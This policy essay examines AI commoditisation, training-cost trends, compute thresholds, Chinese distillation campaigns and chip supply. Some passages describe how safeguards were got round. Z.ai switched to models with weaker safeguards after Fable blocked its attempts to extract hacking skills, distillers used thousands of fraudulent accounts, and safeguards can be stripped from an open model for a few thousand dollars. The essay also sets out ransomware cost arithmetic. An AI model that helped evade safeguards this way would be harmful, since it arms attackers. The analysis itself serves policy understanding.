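Economists call a product a commodity when buyers do not care who made it. Wheat of a given grade is a commodity, so a farmer who asks more than the market price sells nothing. If AI were a commodity, a customer denied one company's model would simply buy another's. Leading developers would also struggle to fund better models, because they could not charge extra for being ahead.

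American companies' use of Chinese models partly supports this view. The House report of November 2026 found that companies were adopting the models for their price, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so this use doesn't appear in sales figures.

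The same investigation also found evidence against the commodity view. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, much longer than it takes to switch suppliers of a commodity such as wheat. The two Republican chairmen who led the investigation were arguing for a national effort to build American open-weight models, so they had a reason to emphasize dependence on Chinese models. But if switching is as hard as they fear, Chinese models are not interchangeable with American ones.

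In mid-2026, open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could assign to a named open or closed model. But OpenRouter is an unusual market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that it handles 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens and notes that it attracts users of open models.

Token shares also don't reflect differences in price. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) points out that premium sellers' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If that held for all closed models, their 30.9 percent of tokens would account for 82 to 93 percent of spending. Some closed models are cheap, so the true share is probably lower, but it would still be 69 percent if closed models cost five times as much as the rest. Consistent with this, OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese open-weight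 models grew to more than half of its traffic, according to Asplund in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

Closed developers have meanwhile grown rapidly. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025, when it made its coding agent Claude Code generally available, and August 2026. They also report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. Cheap and expensive models were both gaining customers, which is easier to explain if they mostly do different work.

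Tunguz (2025) had described such a division a few months earlier. Even very large price differences shifted only some of the demand, and closed developers kept their pricing power where mistakes had serious consequences. Customers who cared most about price moved their work to open-weight models and switched readily among them. DeepSeek's share of open-weight use on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80 percent to 40 percent during 2025 as other Chinese models improved.

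Routine AI work, unlike the hardest work, is becoming close to a commodity, though it doesn't fully meet the textbook definition. Gundlach and colleagues found that hosts charge noticeably different prices for the same model weights, with the original developer often among the more expensive, perhaps because customers trust it to run its own model properly.

Sales of closed models are weaker evidence about security because part of the premium pays for convenience. Cloutier and colleagues say they prefer Fable partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. An army or a gang would build its own tools and might care little about those products. The premium matters to denial mainly because it finances the next model, and so far customers have been willing to pay it.

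### What cheap inference is worth to different attackers

Price has rarely been an obstacle for a terrorist group that wants advice from AI. Ten million tokens, roughly the length of 75 books, would have cost $375 from GPT-4 in 2023. The larger obstacles were that GPT-4 could not help much with a weapon and that OpenAI could monitor the group's questions. A sufficiently capable open-weight model would remove both obstacles, even at GPT-4's price. The House report puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of compute, which a small group could also afford. Further price cuts would change little for such a group unless they let it run a capable model on hardware it can keep at home.

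A criminal firm makes many attempts and expects most of them to fail, so the price of each attempt matters a great deal. An attack is worth trying when the chance of payment times the ransom exceeds the cost. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 ends in a ransom and each attempt costs $42, about the price of the Kimi K3.1 Pro runs that broke into AISI's simulated network. The firm breaks even at a ransom of $42,000. If the price per attempt falls 5.3-fold in a year, the break-even ransom falls to about $8,000, and small clinics and shops become worth attacking. Criminals also have to negotiate ransoms and launder the money, and cheaper tokens help less with those tasks.

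Criminals may already be using cheap models to attack larger targets. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing networks, powered by a DeepSeek model. The tokens probably cost very little compared with the money a bank holds.

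A large state can afford almost any of these prices. Running 10,000 jobs a day at $38 each would cost about $140 million a year, which is small for a major military. The state would have more trouble getting access to the best closed model, or finding enough chips to run a substitute on that scale. Cheap inference can partly make up for using an older model, but only if the state has the chips to run it. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, extra tokens improved results about as much as ten months of model progress.

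## The falling cost of training a model to a given level

Anyone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it, but a developer has to pay that cost first. If today's open-weight developers stopped publishing, the supply of new open-weight models would depend on how many others could afford to replace them. Training a model to a given level of capability gets several times cheaper each year, although training the best model gets more expensive.

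### Rising costs at the frontier, falling costs behind it

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Better chips explain most of the difference. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, enough to turn 3.5-fold growth in spending into about 5.2-fold growth in compute.

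Frontier training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, so the largest projects would have to double their share of the world's new chips every year to sustain that pace.

Better algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Researchers measure this improvement by the compute saved, so a method that needs a quarter of the compute is four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of past language models and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Developers also used far more compute over those years, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues,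 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten, which would leave about twofold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives somewhat higher estimates. It puts models on a single scale of capability and separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms. Suppose capability rises by k whenever the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one, and better algorithms add Δb a year at the same compute. The compute needed for a given capability then falls each year by a factor of

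e^(Δb ÷ k).

With Meta's LLaMA models as the reference, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives a factor of about 5. With LLaMA 2, k is 0.20 and Δb is 0.26, which gives about 4. A second calculation, which measures the quality of the algorithms themselves, gives 8 for LLaMA and 4 for LLaMA 2. The uncertainty is large, with the 95 percent interval for the LLaMA 2 estimate of 4 running from 1, meaning no progress, to 10.

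### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small projects as in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by undoing the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. The improvements and the change of basic design described below together made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at small scale, including innovations they did not test, is less than 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier estimate.

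Most of the missing progress seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM, the usual design for language models until 2017, reads text one piece after another. The Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, processes many pieces at once. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate the difference at about 77 times for the amounts of compute typical of 2017. A second change, in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text, also helps mainly in large projects. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

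The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for modern models are a long extrapolation. If they hold, the smallest developers have gained much less from better algorithms than is usually estimated. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. The table combines several estimates with the 49 percent yearly improvement in chips, and shows how long the cost of training a given capability would take to fall from $1 billion to $1 million.

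| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly saving from algorithms | Yearly saving with better chips | Years until $1 billion becomes $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues' upper limit for small projects | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 5.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 6.0 times | 3.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, LLaMA, algorithmic quality | 8 times | 11.9 times | 2.8 |

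A group with $1 million is larger than the first row implies. At the rates DeepSeek reported in 2024, that sum buys about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The Transformer's advantage is already large at that scale, so the group has benefited from it. The finding matters more for future methods. If the next big improvement helps only in projects a hundred times larger, the leader will get it first, and a mid-sized developer will get it years before a small group does.

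### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1, and news reports put the cost of training it below $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model from which it made R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours, and the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant took only 5,000 hours. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. Making R1 required further training in reasoning, which DeepSeek said in September 2025 had cost $294,000.

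DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million figure left out its earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the H800 chips, which DeepSeek owned but priced as if rented. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. Commentators nonetheless compared the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, likens this to comparing what one person spends on apples with what another spends on food. On a like-for-like basis, DeepSeek did spend less, but by a much smaller margin.

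The omitted costs are large for other developers too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. So a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have invented V3. But DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and a developer that follows them can skip many of the failed experiments. The cost of a single run is therefore a fair guide to what a competent imitator has to pay, though it greatly understates the cost of staying near the frontier.

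The figure also fits the trend better than the reaction to it suggested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a somewhat better model that his company had trained seven to 10 months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, a sixfold yearly fall would have cut the cost of matching it to between $7 million and $11 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3 cost a little less than that and was not quite as good. Amodei supports export controls and had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but that doesn't change the arithmetic. R1 may have been further below the trend. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and o1 ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

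Developers have since published less of the information outsiders need to estimate training costs. When a news report in late 2025 put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, Moonshot replied that the number was not official and that a total was hard to give because so much of the money goes on research and experiments. CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, points out that DeepSeek's 2026 report on V4, unlike its report on V3, does not mention which chips the company used. Without that information, nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the simple calculation of multiplying chip-hours by rental price. US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which, if true, would be one reason not to name them.

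A company's funding gives a rough idea of the full cost. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, two months before it released Kimi K3. A company that could stay a few months behind the frontier for $5 million a model would hardly need that much. Raising $2 billion is beyond a criminal gang but within reach of many governments.

### Legal thresholds based on compute

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models to regulate, because a developer knows the figure before anyone tests the model. A US rule issued in January 2025, but never enforced, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since controlling those would have achieved little. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold.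 The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations would take 30 times as many and cost about $170 million on DeepSeek's assumptions.

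If chips keep improving by 49 percent a year, the same 10^26 operations will cost about $51 million after three years. By then, frontier developers would be using 125 times as much compute as at the start, and a rule that once covered only the leaders would cover many companies well behind them. If algorithms improve fourfold a year over the same period, a capability that first required 10^26 operations would require about 1.6 × 10^24, half of what was used to train V3, and the rule would no longer cover it.

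How a government should adjust the threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. It has to keep raising the threshold if it wants to monitor the leading developers, but keep lowering it if it wants to deny a given capability to certain actors. A fixed threshold serves both purposes for only a year or two, and repeated lowering eventually makes the rule cover so many developers that nobody can enforce it.

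Counting training operations also misses abilities that a developer takes from another company's model. A small model trained on the answers of a much larger one may stay far below the threshold, because the compute used to train the larger model counts toward the other company's total.

### Copying methods, hiring staff and distillation

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet open-weight models stayed only months behind. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked how developers with a tenth of the compute could keep up. Inventing better algorithms would help these developers only if they did it faster than the leaders, which Epoch AI doubts they can do. Testing an idea at scale takes compute, and the leaders can outbid others for researchers. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000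 at DeepSeek.

Followers can also copy methods by reading published papers, hiring people who worked at leading companies and working out the rest from hints. In 2021, a small academic team built a rough equivalent of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing little more than its outline. After OpenAI showed that models could learn to reason at length, several other developers did the same within months, some with several times less compute. But a follower that learns of a method on the day a model is released still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps advancing meanwhile. Leaders also copy from followers, especially those that publish everything. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

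Distillation helps the follower more clearly. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" on them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes this project, which Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

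DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with only about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of V3's training data. Epoch AI gives the results in percent.

| Model | Active parameters | Hard competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
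| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student based on Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On the easier mathematics, a student with 7 billion parameters nearly equals its teacher, but on the science questions, which require more knowledge, it scores 22 points lower. A small group that wants one narrow skill can therefore get a lot from distillation, while a developer that wants broad abilities still needs a large student.

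Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. The reduction is limited partly because a model also has to learn from trial and error. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, an American developer that also distils. He writes that distilled text mostly gives a model a start, and that the large gains come later, when the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check. He suspects that Chinese developers prefer distillation to paying human experts because it costs much less, and thinks they could find the experts in China if they had to.

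### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms forbid this without permission, and the company doesn't sell access in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. That month, OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, "including through new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One (2026)).

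The alleged scale then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
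| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

That same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described these campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

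None of the three companies replied publicly to Anthropic's first accusations, TechInformed reported at the time. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the seven.

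China's Commerce Ministry answered for the companies after American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denies the charge, alleges a double standard and says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argues that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. The dates partly support this. Moonshot released Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic first released Fable 5, and Fable was switched off for about half that time. Moonshot could not have built a whole model from Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in the last stage of training, or used older Claude models earlier.

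American companies copy from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 agent with help from Kimi, as Fortune reported. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so neither company had to deceive anyone to get access.

Not every Chinese developer relied on distillation. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Interconnect argued that developers inside big technology groups need distillation less because they can train on data from the rest of the group. Anthropic's later figures weaken that argument, since the company attributes by far the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, which is such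 a group.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them. Some will have been used to grade answers or clean data, which other models could have done nearly as well. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation speeds up followers, but that the campaigns Anthropic described in February probably had very mixed effects. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work replied that it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Neither side has published a measurement that would settle this. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

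### What dependence would mean for denial

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence that restrictions do not work. But during those years the United States was restricting chips, while Chinese developers could still reach American models through resellers and false accounts. The small gap shows that chip controls did not keep China far behind while it had access to the leaders' models, but it can't show what would happen if that access ended. Anthropic made this argument in February, when it complained that people were wrongly taking the three Chinese developers' progress as proof that export controls are ineffective.

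By a rough estimate, ending access to leaders' models, and so ending distillation, would set a follower back by a little over four months. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve fourfold, effective compute grows 20-fold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute then reaches any given level log 10 ÷ log 20 = 0.77 years after the leader, or about nine months. If distillation cuts the compute it needs to a third, the delay is 0.40 years, or just under five months. The shorter delay is close to the four-month lag that Epoch AI measures for open-weight models, but the match is weak evidence because the threefold saving is only one reading of "several times". On these assumptions, a small gap doesn't show that followers could keep up without access to leaders' models, though losing access would not put them years behind.

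The effect may be larger or smaller for a dangerous ability. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. It turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which Z.ai's staff thought had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 still became the best open-weight model for hacking, so safeguards at one company did not protect the others. Anthropic also found in experiments that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. If so, refusing dangerous requests isn't enough to keep those abilities from a distiller, which contradicts the explanation that Kimi K3 scored poorly on hacking because of Fable's refusals.

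Mythos 5 is a partial test of what happens when a developer limits access to a model. Only trusted partners could use it, and Anthropic saw no attempt to distil it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched it on AISI's simulated networks within five months. However, anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, so the case doesn't show that Moonshot could have done this unaided.

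Anthropic's new safeguards offer a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on Claude. In October, the company reported early results suggesting that the safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent (EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026)). If Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude, the models they train from now on should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23, so most of its training must have taken place before the safeguards could matter. Even a clear effect will take time to appear, because developers keep the answers they have already collected. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil.

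The result will also depend on whether other American companies do the same, since a distiller that loses Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. The law gives these companies little help. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale in June 2026. Chinese officials made no firm commitments when the US Commerce Department raised the matter in Chengdu in July. The surest defence is to sell the best models only to selected customers, but a company that does this loses much of the revenue that pays for its next models.

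Anthropic adds that chip controls also limit distillation, because extracting a model's abilities at scale requires advanced chips. This is doubtful for the simplest kind of distillation, which is training a model on a teacher's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of such answers by February. Training a model of V3's size on that many tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of what V3 took. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the experiments and trial-and-error training that turn those answers into a competitive model.

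If American companies can't keep distillers out, denial would still fail because access leaks, even though followers could not keep up alone. If they can, Chinese developers would have to wait extra months for better models, and so would criminals and small states, because they get their best models from the same few Chinese companies.

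## What a shortage of chips still limits

A shortage of chips limits how much work a country can get out of AI models, even when it can download the weights. Chip controls can therefore still have an effect, although critics often conclude that they are pointless because developers with a tenth of a leader's compute have stayed within months of the leader's models. Those developers kept up partly by copying the leader's methods and training on its outputs.

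### What chips do once a model exists

The most visible use of chips is serving customers. A developer that runs short has to turn people away or charge them more, as DeepSeek did in August 2026. Chips also run agents, models that work through long jobs by themselves. A government that has a model's weights can run as many copies of an agent as its chips can support. Running a hundred copies doesn't make each one more capable, but it lets the government search a hundred programs for flaws at the same time.

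Developers also use chips to make training data for the next model. Suppose a developer runs its model 64 times on each of 10 million programming problems and keeps the attempts that pass an automatic check. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, the model generates 6.4 trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, this takes 37 days on 1,000 chips and less than four days on 10,000.

Many such projects fail, and the failures use chip time too. The developer with 10,000 chips learns within four days that an idea was bad and can test nine more before its competitor finishes testing the first.

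### Two countries with the same model

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Country A has 10 million chips, Country B has 1 million, and both run the same open-weight model. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each agent uses 50, so one chip supports 40 agents. If both countries use all their chips to run agents, A runs 400 million and B runs 40 million.

People in both countries also want to use AI. If the two populations are about the same size and each uses 800,000 chips, A has 9.2 million chips left over and B has 200,000. The table also shows what happens if better software doubles the work each chip can do.

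| Situation | A's agents | B's agents | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips run agents | 400 million | 40 million | 10 times |
| Both countries serve the public first | 368 million | 8 million | 46 times |
| Same, but both double their efficiency | 768 million | 48 million | 16 times |
| Same, but only B doubles its efficiency | 368 million | 48 million | 7.7 times |

A tenfold lead in chips can therefore become a 46-fold lead in spare capacity. If B set aside 200,000 chips to train the next model, it would have no agents. B's government could instead ration what the public gets, which would move B back towards the first row.

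More efficient software helps B more than A because it frees chips that were serving the public. But if both countries have it, A's advantage never falls below tenfold. B can narrow the gap further only with improvements that A lacks, and China's open-weight developers publish many of their improvements.

The value of A's extra agents depends on the job. B's 8 million could search a lot of software for flaws, and a few hundred would be enough for a criminal gang. A shortage of chips therefore does little to stop anyone who needs only a fixed amount of work done. It matters more between two states racing to develop weapons or new models, though even there ten times the agents will rarely produce ten times the discoveries. Nobody has measured how quickly the returns diminish.

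### Estimates of Chinese and American capacity

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with these parts:

| Source of the chips | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
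|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work that Chinese models do, also came to 2.8 million. The agreement may be luck, since the ranges are so wide and the estimates involve so much guesswork.

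On these figures, smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of China's compute, and Chinese-made chips about a third. China has gotten around the American controls mostly through weak enforcement and a gap in the rules, and less by making its own chips. The smuggling estimate could be too low, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

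The rented chips are the hardest to count. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out. Chinese developers seem able to use these chips for large training projects despite the distance, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) believes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

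Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate national shares of AI compute. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI found the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent of what buyers acquired in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the performance, because it relies on weaker chips. The American lead is therefore at least sevenfold, not far from the ten to one in the example. ChinaTalk's total, excluding rented chips, is 9 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents it takes as the world's supply, which is close to Epoch AI's 10 percent.

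The gap is wider between the largest sites. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's operating capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

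Horinger's range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye know of only two Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028. The size of the largest site matters most for training a single big model quickly. A country can serve its users from many smaller sites, so the 7 percent overstates China's disadvantage in everyday use.

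China is not nearly as short of electricity as it is of chips, so it would have somewhere to run more chips if it could get them. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 24 gigawatts of capacity across data centres of all kinds in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, 2.3 times as much.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in H100-equivalents Huawei's estimated output is 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

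CFR maintains that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would be enough to reach half even if Nvidia doubled its own production, but that is still far more than Huawei plans.

The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Epoch AI expects about half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower memory that China can make in large quantities. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. Only about 240,000 combine Huawei's newest design with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and smuggled memory is enough for 80,000 more.

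Many of the chips that analysts count as Chinese are partly foreign. When engineers took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Chinese production of this memory is probably the best early sign of whether the country is overcoming its chip shortage, better than Huawei's chip shipments or announced speeds.

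Measuring Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents makes its position in inference look worse than it is. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's 950DT has about a seventh of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300 but half its memory speed. If the 950DT also costs about half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Nvidia's better software still gives the B300 an advantage, but the shortage probably limits Chinese developers more in training than in serving users.

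On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its small V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The company said the system already handles large-scale traffic from real users. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that most DeepSeek tokens still ran on Western hardware, and it blamed Huawei's chips for a delay in training DeepSeek's next model. The December release is some evidence of progress in running models on Huawei chips, but it doesn't address training.

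DeepSeek's performance figures, in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), are good. A user typically waits about a quarter of a second for the first word of an answer, even with an input of about 98,000 tokens. At full load, one 950DT takes in about 930,000 input tokens a second but has to process only 26,000 of them from scratch, because the other 97 percent repeat text the system has already stored.

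That one card could take in 80 billion tokens a day. A headline on 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) puts DeepSeek's agent tool traffic at 92 trillion tokens a day, from 1.54 million users. If all of it were input to V4.1 Flash with the same amount of repetition, fewer than 1,200 cards could take it in. DeepSeek would need more cards to generate the answers and handle busy hours, but hardly hundreds of thousands. A country with few chips can evidently serve a small model to many people.

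### Whether free models make chips more valuable

Lennart Heim, who worked with Pilz on the access and performance effects, expected in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he argued that the United States would keep its real advantage, far more and better chips. The spread of free models strengthens his argument, because models need chips to run, so making models free increases demand for chips. If every country has the same model, the country with the most chips gets the most work out of it.

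DeepSeek's own figures partly support this. It calculates that a 950DT brings in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices. If a card costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, one running at full capacity would bring in that much revenue in seven weeks. Electricity and staff cost money and no service is always full, but that return should still attract competitors until prices fall. Prices will stay high if those competitors can't get the chips.

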